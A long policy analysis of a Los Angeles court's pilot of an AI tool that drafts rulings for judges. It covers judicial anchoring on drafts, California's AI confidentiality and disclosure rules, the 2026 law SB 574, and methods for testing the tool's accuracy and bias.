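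No published experiment seems to have compared the decisions of judges given finished AI-drafted rulings on contested motions with those of judges given only the briefs. Existing studies suggest that drafts are likely to influence outcomes, but they don't show how often a draft would change one.

### The dispute over uniformity

Learned Hand's founder, Klapper, presents consistency as a benefit. He told the Daily Journal, in a remark Kralik quotes, that he hopes people will get "the same justice in Richmond, Virginia as you do in Richmond, California." Kralik considers a lack of independent thinking worse than a lack of conformity.

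Judges can be seriously inconsistent. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites studies that found extreme differences among judges in asylum and immigration cases, even though the cases were randomly assigned. Daily Journal's *AI v. Judicial transparency* (2025) points to some judges' failure to apply legal principles consistently when a party is unsympathetic. Litigants whose results depend on which judge is available have reason to want more uniformity. A famous study of parole rulings offers weaker evidence of inconsistency. It found that favorable decisions became rarer during a session and recovered after a meal break, but a later analysis cited in *Generative Gap Filling* attributed much of the pattern to the order of the cases.

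Language models seem to be more consistent than judges, and to decide differently. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The case came in four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which responded strongly to precedent. Law students had responded much as the model did. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model act more like the judges, but none worked.

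In a second experiment, on which state's or country's law should govern a dispute, human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Posner described both experiments in an April 2026 lecture, which the University of Chicago Law School reported in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He doesn't conclude that the models would make better judges, and asked whether his audience would want law students on the bench. He wants a human to decide even those cases so close that the result is a coin flip, "so we can argue about it."

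GPT-4o is an old model, and Learned Hand's prompts may change how its models reason. But if its drafts show the same tendency, they would pull judges toward a strict reading of precedent. This might be an improvement on summary judgment, because sympathy isn't supposed to decide whether a material fact is in dispute. It would be less welcome in a class-action settlement, where the judge has to decide whether the deal is fair to class members who aren't in court.

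Kralik's better argument concerns questions that no higher court has answered. His example is *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand used a formula to decide whether a barge owner should have kept a crewman aboard. An owner who skips a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident and L the loss it would cause. If keeping a crewman aboard costs $50 and prevents a 1% chance of a $10,000 loss, the expected loss is $100 and the owner should pay for the crewman. Few trial rulings are that inventive, but when trial judges disagree on a new question, their different answers give appellate courts more to work with. If most of them start from the same draft, an appellate court may think they reached the same answer independently.

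The personal style feature could hide this. Six judges might post rulings that sound different but rest on the same software's reading of a case. If the samples also pull a draft toward each judge's usual results, the tool would preserve the inconsistency that Klapper hopes to reduce.

Virginia and California also have different laws, so the same facts may properly lead to different results. Uniformity is easiest to defend when judges apply one state's settled rule to similar facts.

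### Whether California law reserves judging for people

Kralik argues that the law already limits judging to humans. He cites article VI, section 15 of the California Constitution, which requires judges to be persons who are members of the bar or have served as judges. He also cites sections 166 and 170 of the Code of Civil Procedure, under which judges "hear" matters and have a "duty" to decide them.

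This is a convincing argument against software that issues its own rulings, but nobody in the pilot proposes that. It probably doesn't rule out AI drafting, because none of the three sections specifies who must write the first version of an order. Section 15 covers who may hold the office, and section 166 covers what judges may do in chambers. Section 170 is one of the rules on disqualification, where the duty to decide keeps judges from avoiding cases without a good reason.

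Research attorneys already draft rulings, and courts often tell a lawyer in the case to write the order, as happened in the dispute over the divorced couple's dog. A reading of the law strict enough to ban Learned Hand's drafts would put those practices in doubt too.

The provisions are more relevant to a judge who signs a draft without thinking about the motion, and so has arguably neither heard nor decided it. But a losing party would have great difficulty proving this, because the signed order would look the same if the judge had considered the motion. The outcome of an appeal would normally depend on whether the ruling was right.

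In *The thinking judge cannot be automated*, Kralik (2026) asks more of judges than the statutes clearly require. He accepts AI as a tool but says judges must personally read the key pleadings and evidence, evaluate the law and credibility, and write the essential parts of their decisions. In his earlier column, he urged courts to adopt principles like those of ADR Services, a private dispute resolution company with which he is affiliated. The company's policy bars arbitrators from delegating factual findings, legal conclusions, credibility determinations or the drafting of awards to AI, but it doesn't bind the courts.

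### Writing as part of deciding

Michael Kelley, a judge in Paso Robles who handles civil, probate and appellate matters, published *Does the future of judging look like Billings Learned Hand* a week after McCormack's article. Kelley (2026) grants that AI may make courts more efficient but maintains that it cannot replace the human judgment and reasoning in a written decision, or the legitimacy that comes with them.

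One reason to agree with him is that writing can expose a bad decision. A judge who plans to grant summary judgment in the supermarket case has to explain why the stock clerk's testimony doesn't create a dispute for the jury. The judge may try several sentences, find that none works, and deny the motion. Software asked to justify granting the motion can produce a fluent explanation in seconds, so the judge may never notice the difficulty. Section 437c requires a judge who grants summary judgment to state the reasons and refer to the evidence, but reasons the judge didn't work out are a weaker test of the judge's thinking.

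Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appellate judge, says in ABA Journal that he uses AI to search records and summarize testimony but won't use it to make decisions, because people want "a human being struggling through the difficulties of a case."

McCormack would presumably answer that judges have long signed prose written by clerks. Posner doubts that a model's stated reasons are what produced its answer, but he also sees a gap between how human judges justify decisions and how they reach them. So Kelley's argument doesn't show that every judge-written ruling reveals the judge's true reasoning. It is most persuasive for motions where the judge is unsure, and much less persuasive for a routine order that nobody opposes.

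### Ways to keep control

The court has publicly described the pilot's review requirement without specifying what judges should read first. Judges who want to limit a draft's influence on their decisions have several options.

| Practice | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Read the briefs before the draft | Much of the time the draft would save | Indirect, from anchoring experiments |
| Write down a provisional view before opening the draft | A few more minutes | Indirect, from pathology |
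| Ask for a memo without a recommendation | Someone must still write the ruling | Indirect, from law students |
| Ask for drafts of both outcomes | Twice as much text to check | Apparently untested with judges |
| Train judges in which tasks to give the software | Nine hours of lectures in Pakistan, plus assignments | Direct, from a randomized experiment with judges |

Training has the best evidence of any method for keeping the decision with the judge. In an experiment in Pakistan, judges who received specific training used JudgeGPT more for improving text and summarizing, and less for open-ended legal questions, than judges who had the chatbot but took only the general course. They also seemed more willing to make a decision themselves and then ask the chatbot to carry it out. The experiment doesn't show that training made them less likely to follow a wrong draft.

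When Xavier Rodriguez, the federal judge in Texas, knows an area of law well, he already sometimes reaches his judgment before having AI draft the ruling, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026). The draft therefore cannot influence his initial decision. *Stuck on Suggestions* offers some support for this approach, since it suggests that experts who are more confident in their own first judgment may defer less to AI. But a judge who has recorded a view may also look for confirmation of it, and *Man and machine* lists confirmation bias among the errors that researchers have found in judges. The software may then make a hasty decision look well reasoned.

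Deciding first doesn't necessarily satisfy critics either. In February 2026 a federal appeals court commented on an interview in which Rodriguez, the trial judge in a Texas election case, had discussed using AI in his work. The court wasn't sure whether he had used it in that case, but it warned against any public perception that judges outsource their judgment, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reports.

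A memo without a recommendation still selects the facts and cases the judge sees. Pointing the reader to the original text may work better than summarizing it. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut working time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in San Diego, uses AI as a "thought partner" and asks it what questions to ask the parties in technical cases. She told ABA Journal that some of the suggestions are junk but that evaluating them helps her think. A Los Angeles judge could similarly write a provisional ruling and ask Learned Hand for the best arguments against it.

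Requesting drafts of both outcomes is the option that software makes much easier. A research attorney would rarely have time to write two full rulings on one motion, and a judge who changed their mind would no longer have to start over. In the supermarket case, a draft denying summary judgment would need a disputed fact, so the software would be more likely to look for the clerk's testimony that the other draft left out. The judge could then see what the court would have to believe to reach each result. But software can write a respectable ruling for a weak position, and two polished drafts may make an easy motion look close.

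## Following California's rules on confidentiality and disclosure

California's courts have two sets of provisions on generative AI, both in force since September 1, 2025, five months before the Los Angeles pilot began. Rule 10.430 is binding. It requires any court that doesn't prohibit generative AI to have a written policy covering all AI use by its staff, and AI use by its judges outside their "adjudicative role", which roughly means outside deciding cases. Standard 10.80 covers judges when they are deciding cases, but it is only guidance. So the state's binding AI rules generally don't cover how a judge uses a draft ruling from Learned Hand, and California doesn't regulate whether the judge reads the briefs or the draft first.

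### What the rule and the standard contain

The text of both is in the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025).

| Subject | Under Rule 10.430, a court's policy must | Under Standard 10.80, a judge deciding a case should |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Prohibit entering confidential, personal identifying or other nonpublic information into a public AI system | Not enter it |
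| Discrimination | Prohibit using AI to discriminate unlawfully against protected groups or disparately affect them | Not use AI in this way |
| Accuracy | Require reasonable steps to verify AI material and correct errors | Take the same steps, including for material that others prepared |
| Harmful content | Require reasonable steps to remove biased, offensive or harmful content | Take the same steps, including for material that others prepared |
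| Disclosure | Require a clear label on any work provided to the public that consists entirely of AI output | Consider whether to disclose AI use in content provided to the public |
| Other duties | Require compliance with laws, court policies and ethics rules | Be mindful of the same duties, according to a comment on the standard |

A task force that the state's chief justice set up in May 2024 wrote both. The Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025) include the task force's report on the 19 public comments it received. One came from Judge Karnow of San Francisco, who pointed out that the draft rule applied only to courts that "permit" AI, so a court could escape it by saying nothing. The final rule applies to every court that hasn't banned AI.

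The task force also made a less welcome change. The draft would have required people to review AI material for completeness as well as accuracy. The final version dropped completeness so that it would be possible to tell whether someone had complied. That is understandable, but an attorney could arguably comply by checking the bad draft in the supermarket case sentence by sentence, without ever learning about the stock clerk's testimony.

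Courts had until December 15, 2025 to adopt a policy. Santa Barbara Superior Court (2025) adopted its policy on the last day. The policy's examples of generative AI include Lexis+ AI, Westlaw with CoCounsel and Grammarly. In *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules*, Sawicki (2026) found that most of the state's 58 superior courts had decided to allow generative AI.

Neither document defines "adjudicative role". A committee of presiding judges and court executives warned that some judges might put most of their work in that category, which would make the rule hard to enforce against them. The task force left each judge to decide what falls in the category. The missing definition matters little for Learned Hand, because ruling on a motion is adjudicative by any definition.

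### Why judges get only guidance

Six commenters wanted to ban the use of AI for adjudicative tasks such as writing opinions and orders. The task force replied that a ban on anything that might affect a decision would also cover trusted legal research tools and grammar checkers. It thought the California Code of Judicial Ethics was the better place for limits on judges, since the code already requires them to decide cases personally. In its view, the code probably prohibits judges from having generative AI decide issues or write their opinions for them.

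That view is striking for a court testing a product whose standard workflow ends in a draft order. The Los Angeles court could answer that its judges must edit the drafts and that the tool is made for courts. The task force treated purpose-built tools more favorably than general chatbots, but its example was legal research, not drafting.

The task force left the question to the state Supreme Court's judicial ethics committees, which don't seem to have answered it. The *Formal Opinions* list from CJEO, the committee that advises California judges on ethics, shows two opinions for 2026, one about appointing a colleague's spouse as a child's lawyer and the other about judges' former mentees.

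In his comment on the draft standard, Justice Lamar Baker of the state Court of Appeal objected to issuing it before the ethical guidance was ready and said the two should "go hand in hand". More than a year after the standard took effect, judges are testing AI drafts without that guidance.

### Four uses of Learned Hand

If a research attorney uses the tool to write a memo on the store's motion for summary judgment in the supermarket case, the court's policy under Rule 10.430 applies because the attorney is court staff. The attorney must take reasonable steps to check the memo and remove biased content. The attorney doesn't have to disclose the use of AI, even after changing nothing, because the memo goes to the judge and not to the public. The rule doesn't require the attorney to tell the judge either. Standard 10.80 advises judges to verify AI material that others prepared for them, but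 a judge who doesn't know that AI wrote the memo has no special reason to verify it.

If the judge generates a tentative ruling and edits it, Standard 10.80 applies instead. The judge should verify the draft and consider disclosing the use of AI, but doesn't have to disclose it. The ethics code still applies, though it is unclear how much editing would make the ruling the judge's own work. The pilot requires judges to edit every draft, but changing two words might satisfy that requirement.

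A judge who posts the draft unedited breaks that requirement, and probably the ethics code too if the task force read the code correctly. The state rule still doesn't require a label, because its disclosure provision doesn't cover judges deciding cases. A label is arguably required if a research attorney generated the ruling and the judge approved it unchanged, because court staff would then have produced a public document consisting entirely of AI output, even though the parties would receive the same document. The task force acknowledged that rulings partly written by staff attorneys could cause this sort of difficulty, but it preferred that to making disclosure optional for everyone.

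Finally, suppose staff upload Ortiz's whole file, which includes the hospital records for her broken wrist. The court's policy applies, and Rule 10.430 bars staff from entering medical information into a public generative AI system. If a judge uploads the file to decide the motion, Standard 10.80 advises against entering the records into a public system but doesn't forbid it. Both the ban and the advice apply only if Learned Hand is a "public" system.

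The long list of protected information includes the addresses and phone numbers of parties, and state law requires people without a lawyer to put theirs on every paper they file. If Learned Hand were a public system, staff could upload almost nothing from those litigants. It is less clear whether the ban covers details that are already public in the court's files. The phrase "confidential, personal identifying, or other nonpublic information" suggests that it doesn't, because "other" implies that everything on the list is nonpublic. An optional clause in the council's model policy avoids this problem by keeping all filed documents out of public AI systems.

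### What makes an AI system public

Under California's final rule, a generative AI system is public if it "allows anyone other than court staff or judicial officers to access the data" that a court uploads, or to train AI systems on it. Systems that the court itself creates or manages are exempt. The draft that went out for comment, the Judicial Council of California's *Judicial Branch Administration* (2025), also included a test based on whether anyone could sign up for the system, which is what most people would mean by "public." The final rule dropped that test.

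Learned Hand sells only to courts, but even a product with a single customer would be public if an outside company could train on that customer's files. A popular chatbot might not be public if a contract barred anyone outside the court from accessing the court's data.

Files in Learned Hand can pass through several companies. To summarize a deposition, for example, the software has to send at least some of the text to a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. It isn't public whether the text goes to those companies' own servers or to copies of the models in a cloud account with tighter controls. An employee of one of the companies might be able to read the text while fixing a fault or investigating misuse.

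A supplier might also keep a copy of the information, which an employee or a hacker could read later. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in that state, recommends "zero data retention", which means that the model never retains the information and the provider's servers permanently erase it as soon as the user deletes it. The agency warns that some business-class tools don't support this. Storing a copy is different from training on it and wouldn't by itself make a system public under California's rules.

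The definition also has a gap. "Court staff" includes contractors and anyone else working on the court's behalf, so Learned Hand's employees may count as court staff. This is practical, since a vendor's technicians sometimes need to see a customer's data. But the definition's training test also exempts court staff, so on this reading Learned Hand could train on court files without its product counting as public. The task force is very unlikely to have intended that. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are less likely to be working on the court's behalf, since their agreements are presumably with Learned Hand.

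### The contract's data terms

A contract can close this gap. California Courts' *GenAI Contract Provisions* offers sample clauses for courts that buy AI. One forbids the contractor from using confidential or nonpublic court data to train or improve AI unless the court agrees in writing. Another makes the contractor liable for hallucinations that harm the product's output. For riskier projects, other clauses give the court ownership of its prompts and the resulting drafts, access to security logs, and the right to audit the output for accuracy and bias.

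Los Angeles may have used these clauses, changed them or left them out. CalMatters obtained the contract, but its article doesn't describe the data terms, and neither the court nor the company appears to have published them. So outsiders don't know whether Learned Hand may train on court files, whether the same limits bind its three model suppliers, or what will happen to the files when the pilot ends. San Francisco's court raised that last issue in its comment on the draft rule. It proposed letting courts put confidential information into a provider's system if the contract barred outside access and training and kept those limits in force indefinitely after it ended.

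The Los Angeles court says its AI policies are consistent with the state's rule and standard, according to Hoodline (2026). If it follows them, it must either treat Learned Hand as nonpublic or keep private information out of the tool. The first is more likely, and the court may well be right that the tool is nonpublic, since a company that sells only to courts has a strong commercial reason not to misuse their files. But outsiders can't check this without the contract terms. The court also says it tests only on decided motions, but that doesn't remove the confidentiality concern, because Ortiz's hospital records are just as private after the ruling as before it.

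### From "a substantial portion" to "entirely"

The draft of Rule 10.430 would have required disclosure whenever AI output made up "a substantial portion" of a work provided to the public. Twelve of the 19 commenters wanted to change the disclosure provisions of the rule or the standard, but disagreed about how. The Orange County Bar Association wanted disclosure of any material reliance on AI, because even a small AI contribution can influence a document.

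The Los Angeles court wanted disclosure to be optional for staff as well as judges. It argued that if people verify accuracy and remove bias, also requiring disclosure "appears redundant", and it compared AI to word processors and legal research databases. The argument is convincing for the court's examples, a routine email and a message for a bar publication, but less convincing for a ruling, where a reader may reasonably want to know who did the analysis. The court made this argument about ten months before its judges began testing Learned Hand.

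Many commenters also complained that "substantial" was vague. One asked whether it meant a percentage of the text or an important passage of any length. In its report to the Judicial Council of California, the task force said it was too early to define the word because courts were only beginning to find uses for AI. It chose "entirely" to cover chatbots and other content that no person had created or edited. It also feared that a broader requirement would cause unjustified mistrust, because readers might take an AI label to mean the work was unreliable or no human had been involved.

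"Entirely" sets a clearer threshold for disclosure than "a substantial portion", but it is also very easy to avoid. The pilot requires judges to edit every draft, so no ruling from it should consist entirely of AI output. This requirement is meant to prevent blind reliance on the software, but it also keeps the software's use below the threshold for disclosure.

The change matters for the work of research attorneys. If an attorney wrote a tentative ruling mostly with Learned Hand, the draft rule would arguably have required a label when the court posted it, but under the final rule, editing one sentence is probably enough to avoid the label. The change made no difference to rulings that judges draft themselves, since mandatory disclosure never covered those.

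### What Los Angeles and Riverside disclose

Mihalovich and Johnson reported that both courts' policies require disclosure only when generative AI wrote an entire motion, decision or other document. If the policies cover judges' decisions, they are stricter than Rule 10.430 requires, which the rule allows. They still wouldn't require Riverside to disclose its research memos, because AI rarely writes all of an edited memo and the memos normally stay inside the court.

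Neither the rule nor the standard requires either court to tell plaintiffs about testing on their cases, and both courts refused to say whether plaintiffs know. The disclosure provisions cover what a court provides to the public, so a court can upload a party's papers to an AI tool without notifying anyone.

It is also unclear what Los Angeles would have to disclose. In June, supervising civil judge Lawrence Riff denied that judges are using generative AI to draft orders, saying "It is not true," according to the Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026). This seems to conflict with what Executive Officer Slayton and Judge Jessner have said about drafting, unless Riff meant final orders in pending cases. A lawyer who read all three statements still couldn't tell whether a particular tentative ruling began as an AI draft.

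### The argument over mandatory disclosure

Kralik, the retired Los Angeles judge, wants judges to tell litigants whenever they use a program that "mimics judicial decision making". He also wants the program's development and the information that goes into it to be open to criticism.

In his comment on the draft standard, Justice Baker wrote that without such a duty, an appellate judge could upload the briefs and the record, ask an AI program for an opinion, read it and file it without telling the parties or even the other judges on the case. He thought approving a standard that allowed this would itself damage public confidence. If courts had to use AI to decide cases, he wanted them to begin with something like a small pilot and to be much more open about what the participating courts were doing. The Los Angeles court is running a small pilot, but it has not been as open about it as Baker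 wanted.

Disclosure also has a practical use, and it is most useful before the hearing, when the judge can still easily change the result. When a tentative ruling goes against Ortiz, her lawyer has an evening to decide whether to contest it and what to say. A lawyer who knows that the ruling began as an AI draft can look first for evidence that the software left out, and is more likely to notice that the ruling omits the stock clerk. Otherwise, the lawyer may assume that someone at the court read the deposition and found the stock clerk unhelpful.

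There are also reasonable arguments against requiring disclosure. Judges don't normally tell the parties which parts of a ruling a research attorney wrote. A label would give every losing party an excuse to blame the software, and judges would have to spend hearing time on those complaints. If the duty to disclose covered all generative AI, including Lexis, Westlaw and Grammarly, labels might appear on so many rulings that readers would ignore them. San Francisco's court pointed out that text passes through many drafts, so a court would have to track the use of AI from the beginning to know what to disclose.

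These are good arguments against labeling every use of AI, but weaker ones against a narrower duty to say when software drafted the legal analysis or proposed the result. A judge wouldn't need to measure percentages or mention a grammar checker, and tracking shouldn't be difficult for six judges using one product. One sentence at the end of a tentative ruling would be enough. Some litigants might trust the ruling less, but that isn't a good reason to withhold information that could help them find a mistake.

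### The law California passed in 2026

The legislature considered a broad version of the duty Kralik wants. As amended on June 22, 2026, Senate Bill 574 would have required judges to disclose whether they, or anyone who helped research or draft a ruling, had relied on generative AI. That would have covered rulings based on Learned Hand memos in Riverside as well as AI drafts in Los Angeles. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) shows that lawmakers then agreed to replace the disclosure rule with a requirement that the Judicial Council revisit Standard 10.80 every two years.

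The same document lists the American Arbitration Association as an opponent of the bill. The association's chief executive is McCormack, the former Michigan chief justice who defends AI clerks, and it offers an "AI Arbitrator" that can generate decisions in construction disputes. The bill also restricted arbitrators' use of AI, so the association's opposition may be unrelated to disclosure by judges.

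The governor signed the bill on September 30. According to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), which reproduces the signed text, the council must publicly revisit the standard and revise it as needed to reflect developments in generative AI. Neither the standard nor Rule 10.430 appears to have changed since 2025, and the pilot is due to end in early 2027, so its judges will probably work under the current guidance throughout.

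The new law is much stricter with lawyers. California Courts' *Use AI?* (2026) explains that they must disclose to the court any use of generative AI in the documents they submit. They may not file a citation they haven't personally verified, and a judge can sanction them if they do. They also may not enter nonpublic information into an AI system unless access is limited to themselves and people they have authorized who are bound to keep it confidential. This restriction is clearer than the courts' definition of a public system because it shows when a software company may handle the data.

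If the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, as most bills signed this year will, it will apply during the last part of the pilot. The store's lawyer will then have to disclose using AI to polish a brief, while the judge will be free to post a ruling that AI mostly wrote without disclosing that. The difference has some justification, since lawyers account for far more of the known AI errors than judges do. But the parties can't disregard a bad ruling the way a judge can disregard a bad brief. They have to obey it or appeal.

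The law may also affect the court's research attorneys. If writing a memo for a judge counts as practicing law and submitting a document to the court, they will have to tell the judge when they have used Learned Hand. This reading is uncertain because the legislature was probably thinking of lawyers who represent clients.

People without a lawyer don't have the new duty to disclose, although judges can already sanction them for filing baseless claims. Local rules can partly fill this gap. Santa Clara County Superior Court requires anyone who files AI material to review it and take reasonable steps to correct errors. It also requires disclosure of AI-generated text, recordings and images in ex parte filings, which are requests made with little or no notice to the other side. Requiring disclosure in these filings is sensible because the other side has less chance to catch a mistake.

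### Rules for judges in Arizona and Michigan

Other states have also given judges duties concerning AI. Since January 1, 2026, Arizona's code of judicial conduct has included a comment that a competent judge needs to know the benefits and risks of the technology used in the job. Esquire Solutions' *AI Drives Arizona’s First-in-Nation Judicial Tech Competence Rule* calls this the first such provision in the country. According to Speaker Law's *Ethics Opinion*, the State Bar of Michigan had already concluded in an October 2023 ethics opinion that judges have an ethical obligation to stay competent with advancing technology, including AI. Michigan's Supreme Court became a Learned Hand customer less than two years after that opinion.

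These provisions concern what judges know and don't cover what they tell the parties, so neither would give Ortiz's lawyer the information that Kralik wants litigants to have. They could still help with confidentiality, because a judge who has to understand a tool's risks should find out where uploaded files go. That could be difficult in Los Angeles, where judges don't help negotiate the contract that sets the data terms.

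## Testing whether the tool works

The Los Angeles court says it reviews Learned Hand every quarter. The pilot began in February 2026, so three reviews should have happened by early December, but the court doesn't appear to have published any. A spokesperson told Mihalovich and Johnson that the court holds the tool to the standards it applies to law clerks and research attorneys: accurate research, sound analysis, neutral writing that a judge could use, and reliable work.

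Those are sensible things to want from a memo, but they don't amount to a test because the court hasn't said how many motions it will check, who will check them, or how many mistakes the tool can make and still pass. A supervisor can judge a new clerk by loose standards because the two work together for months. The six judges' general impressions of the software are less reliable. If one draft in 30 contained a serious error, a judge who used 25 drafts would have a 43% chance of never getting a bad one.

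Riverside is asking a more modest question, whether the tool helps staff at all. The seven attorneys can say whether they like it, but people can like a tool that makes their work worse, and it may help with some tasks and not others. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), a field experiment, people who used generative AI on a document task scored 17% higher for quality and improved their completion time by 34%. On a data task, the AI users scored 12% lower and saved no significant time. A discovery motion is closer to the first task. An attorney fee motion, which involves adding up hours and rates, has much in common with the second, so Riverside should measure the two separately.

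### Old motions or live cases

The court's officials and the company have described the pilot in ways that are hard to fit together.

| Date (2026) | Source | Account |
|---|---|---|
| March | Learned Hand's press release | The tool helps judges "prepare for and manage cases before them" |
| March | Court officials, in the Los Angeles Times | Judges must review and edit a draft before adopting it as a tentative ruling |
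| May | David Slayton, executive officer | Six judges and their attorneys mainly use the tool for research, summaries and help with drafting tentative rulings |
| May | Court spokesperson | Testing uses motions already decided, apart from live cases |
| May | The contract, as CalMatters reported it | The court may test on live cases |
| June | Lawrence Riff, supervising civil judge | Judges are not using generative AI to draft orders |

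The contract is the easiest to reconcile with the other accounts because it covers what the court may do, not what it has done. If the court tested the tool with practice rulings on old motions, that would explain most of the other accounts, including Riff's.

The press release doesn't fit the spokesperson's statement, since "cases before them" normally means pending cases. The company may have been describing what the product is for, or the court may have planned live use in March and dropped it by May. It seems less likely that the spokesperson meant only the formal evaluation and that judges also use the tool in their daily work, because the same spokesperson said the court was months or years from implementing such a tool. That would be an odd thing to say if judges were already using it on pending motions.

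No one can tell from public statements how many files were uploaded to Learned Hand before the judge ruled on the motion. The court could find out in an afternoon by comparing each file's upload date with the date of the ruling, and it could publish the number without revealing anything confidential about any case.

The court can use closed motions to measure the accuracy of drafts, but it will eventually need motions that nobody has decided yet to learn how drafts affect judges at work.

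### Michigan's comparison with past work

Learned Hand's first known test was in Michigan, where a workgroup of the Michigan Judicial Council (2024) had recommended pilot programs for generative AI. According to Learned Hand's August 2025 press release, pilot users at the Michigan Supreme Court "benchmarked" the tool against the court's own work from past cases. The release doesn't give the number of cases, an error rate or how the users graded the results. Neither the company nor the court seems to have published those details since.

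The court later signed a contract, so the users were presumably satisfied. That is some evidence in the tool's favor, but it may not apply to Los Angeles. A supreme court mostly reviews legal questions, often on facts that a lower court has settled. A Los Angeles judge deciding a summary judgment motion has to determine whether the facts are in dispute, and a draft could omit testimony that bears on that question, such as the stock clerk's in the supermarket case.

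Comparing the tool's drafts with past work is still a good way to start. It can't hurt a litigant, and the court can repeat it whenever the software changes.

Old rulings are an imperfect standard for testing the tool because some may be wrong. Worledge and colleagues, who worked with the Los Angeles court to build a separate AI assistant for reviewing default judgments, sampled 92 debt collection cases in which the plaintiff had requested a default judgment. The court had granted all 92 requests, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. If software were graded on how often it agreed with the court, it would score 100% by granting every request, including those six.

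Ho and Martin describe a similar problem at the US Supreme Court. In a 2010 dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer published a 43-page list of federal offices whose heads had a certain protection against being fired. Stanford's research software, STARA, found 93% of them in under an hour, plus at least eight he hadn't listed that plausibly met his criteria. A grader who treated the list as an answer key would have counted those eight as errors.

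So when the draft and the old ruling differ, someone has to check the case file. Worledge and colleagues had three research assistants review each case independently and used the majority answer on each requirement. Before the third review, agreement ranged from 88% to 100%, depending on the requirement. Graders would probably agree less often on whether a witness's testimony creates a triable issue.

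The court would also have to keep the old ruling away from the software. Courts post many rulings online, where an AI company may have collected them for training. The ruling could also be among the papers someone uploads or the judge's writing samples. Motions decided after the models' training ended would be the safest choice.

Even a careful comparison of this kind can't show how a draft affects a judge. A judge who denied a motion last year already has a view of it, so their reaction to a new draft doesn't show how they would have ruled if they had seen the draft first. The court could learn more by giving closed files to judges who have never seen them, and including a draft for a randomly chosen half of the judges. If the judges with drafts reached different results, the drafts would be the likely cause. But the judges would know that nothing depended on their answers, and they wouldn't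 have a crowded calendar or lawyers challenging them at a hearing.

### Grading memos without knowing who wrote them

The court already has a research attorney's memo for many closed motions. Learned Hand could write one from the same papers, and someone could remove the names and match the formatting. Experienced attorneys or retired judges from outside the pilot would grade both without knowing which was which. They should also grade a third version, an AI draft checked by a research attorney, because that is closest to what a judge ought to receive.

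Ho and Martin cite a blinded study of this type in which contract law professors compared answers to common hypothetical questions. The professors preferred the AI's answer to another professor's about 75% of the time. They rated 3.5% of the AI's answers harmful, compared with nearly 40% of one professor's. This is a strong result for AI legal analysis, but a hypothetical question usually contains all the facts needed to answer it, while in a real motion the important fact may be on page 58 of a deposition.

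Graders may also prefer whichever memo reads better, so they should read the case file before either memo and separately count errors that could change the ruling. Otherwise, a well-written memo that omits the stock clerk's testimony could score higher than a clumsy one that includes it.

Some of the test files should contain deliberate errors. When Ho and Martin gave a model questions from an oral argument, one question misstated what an earlier case had decided, and the model accepted the misstatement and reasoned from it. A court could misstate a holding in a copy of a party's brief to see whether Learned Hand catches the error and, if not, whether the research attorney does.

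### Counting the time spent checking

A fair measure of time would run from when an attorney opens the file to when the memo is ready for the judge, including all the checking. The court should also decide at random which motions get the tool. If attorneys choose, they may use it on the easy motions, which would make it look faster than it is.

The law students who used the default judgment assistant were 26% faster, saving 12.8 seconds per legal requirement. The court handles as many as 30,000 default judgment requests in debt collection cases a year and spends about four minutes on each, or 2,000 hours a year. A 26% saving would free only about 520 of those hours, roughly a quarter of one full-time job.

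Memos on contested motions take much longer, so the same percentage would save more time on each. The savings still might not cover Learned Hand's price, which for each judge equals the pay for 13 to 16 hours of attorney time a week at Monterey's rates. An attorney who spent 40 hours a week writing memos would save a little over ten hours at 26%, and nearly 14 at the 34% from the public-sector document task. Any time the judge saves would also help cover the price. Attorneys' impression that the tool is quicker isn't enough to show that it pays for itself.

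### Reversals and reconsideration

If AI drafts led to worse rulings, appeals courts might eventually reverse more rulings, and judges might change more of their own when a party asked them to reconsider. Reversals on appeal are an attractive measure because someone outside the pilot decides whether the ruling was wrong. Mehmood and colleagues measured the appeal rate in their experiment with judges in Pakistan and found no rise.

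In Los Angeles, there would be too few rulings to tell whether AI drafts lead judges to change their rulings more often. Suppose judges normally have to change 2% of their rulings on motions, and AI drafts doubled that to 4%. The court would need about 1,140 rulings made with the tool and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Six judges who each issued one such ruling a week would need more than seven years to produce that many.

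Counting reversals would also miss many mistakes. A party that wrongly loses on summary judgment can appeal, but a party whose motion the judge wrongly denies usually has to go to trial before it can appeal, and most cases settle before then. If nobody opposed a class settlement, there may be nobody to appeal it. A party can ask a California judge to reconsider a ruling only on the basis of new or different facts, circumstances or law, not just because it thinks the judge misread the file. The court should track the rates of reversal and reconsideration as a warning of serious trouble, but normal rates wouldn't be good evidence that the drafts are sound.

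### Bias and files that differ only in a name

Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, told Mihalovich and Johnson, "I'm not saying my machine isn't even biased. I'm saying we can test it." He added that people have tested it, and that this is an advantage over humans.

He is right about an important part of this. A court can run the supermarket file through the software as Dana Ortiz's case, change only the plaintiff's name, and run it again. The software can process the second file without memory of the first, whereas a judge would recognize the case. That makes it hard to measure one particular judge's bias, but researchers do test people for bias by giving different versions of a case to different judges, as in the experiment with sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants that Posner and Saran repeated with GPT-4o.

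Worledge and colleagues ran the name test on their default judgment assistant. They made eight versions of each of 155 cases, replacing the defendant's name throughout the file with names that people tend to associate with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white men or women. Across the 1,240 files, the largest gap in average accuracy between any two groups was 0.76 percentage points, and the researchers could rule out gaps larger than two points.

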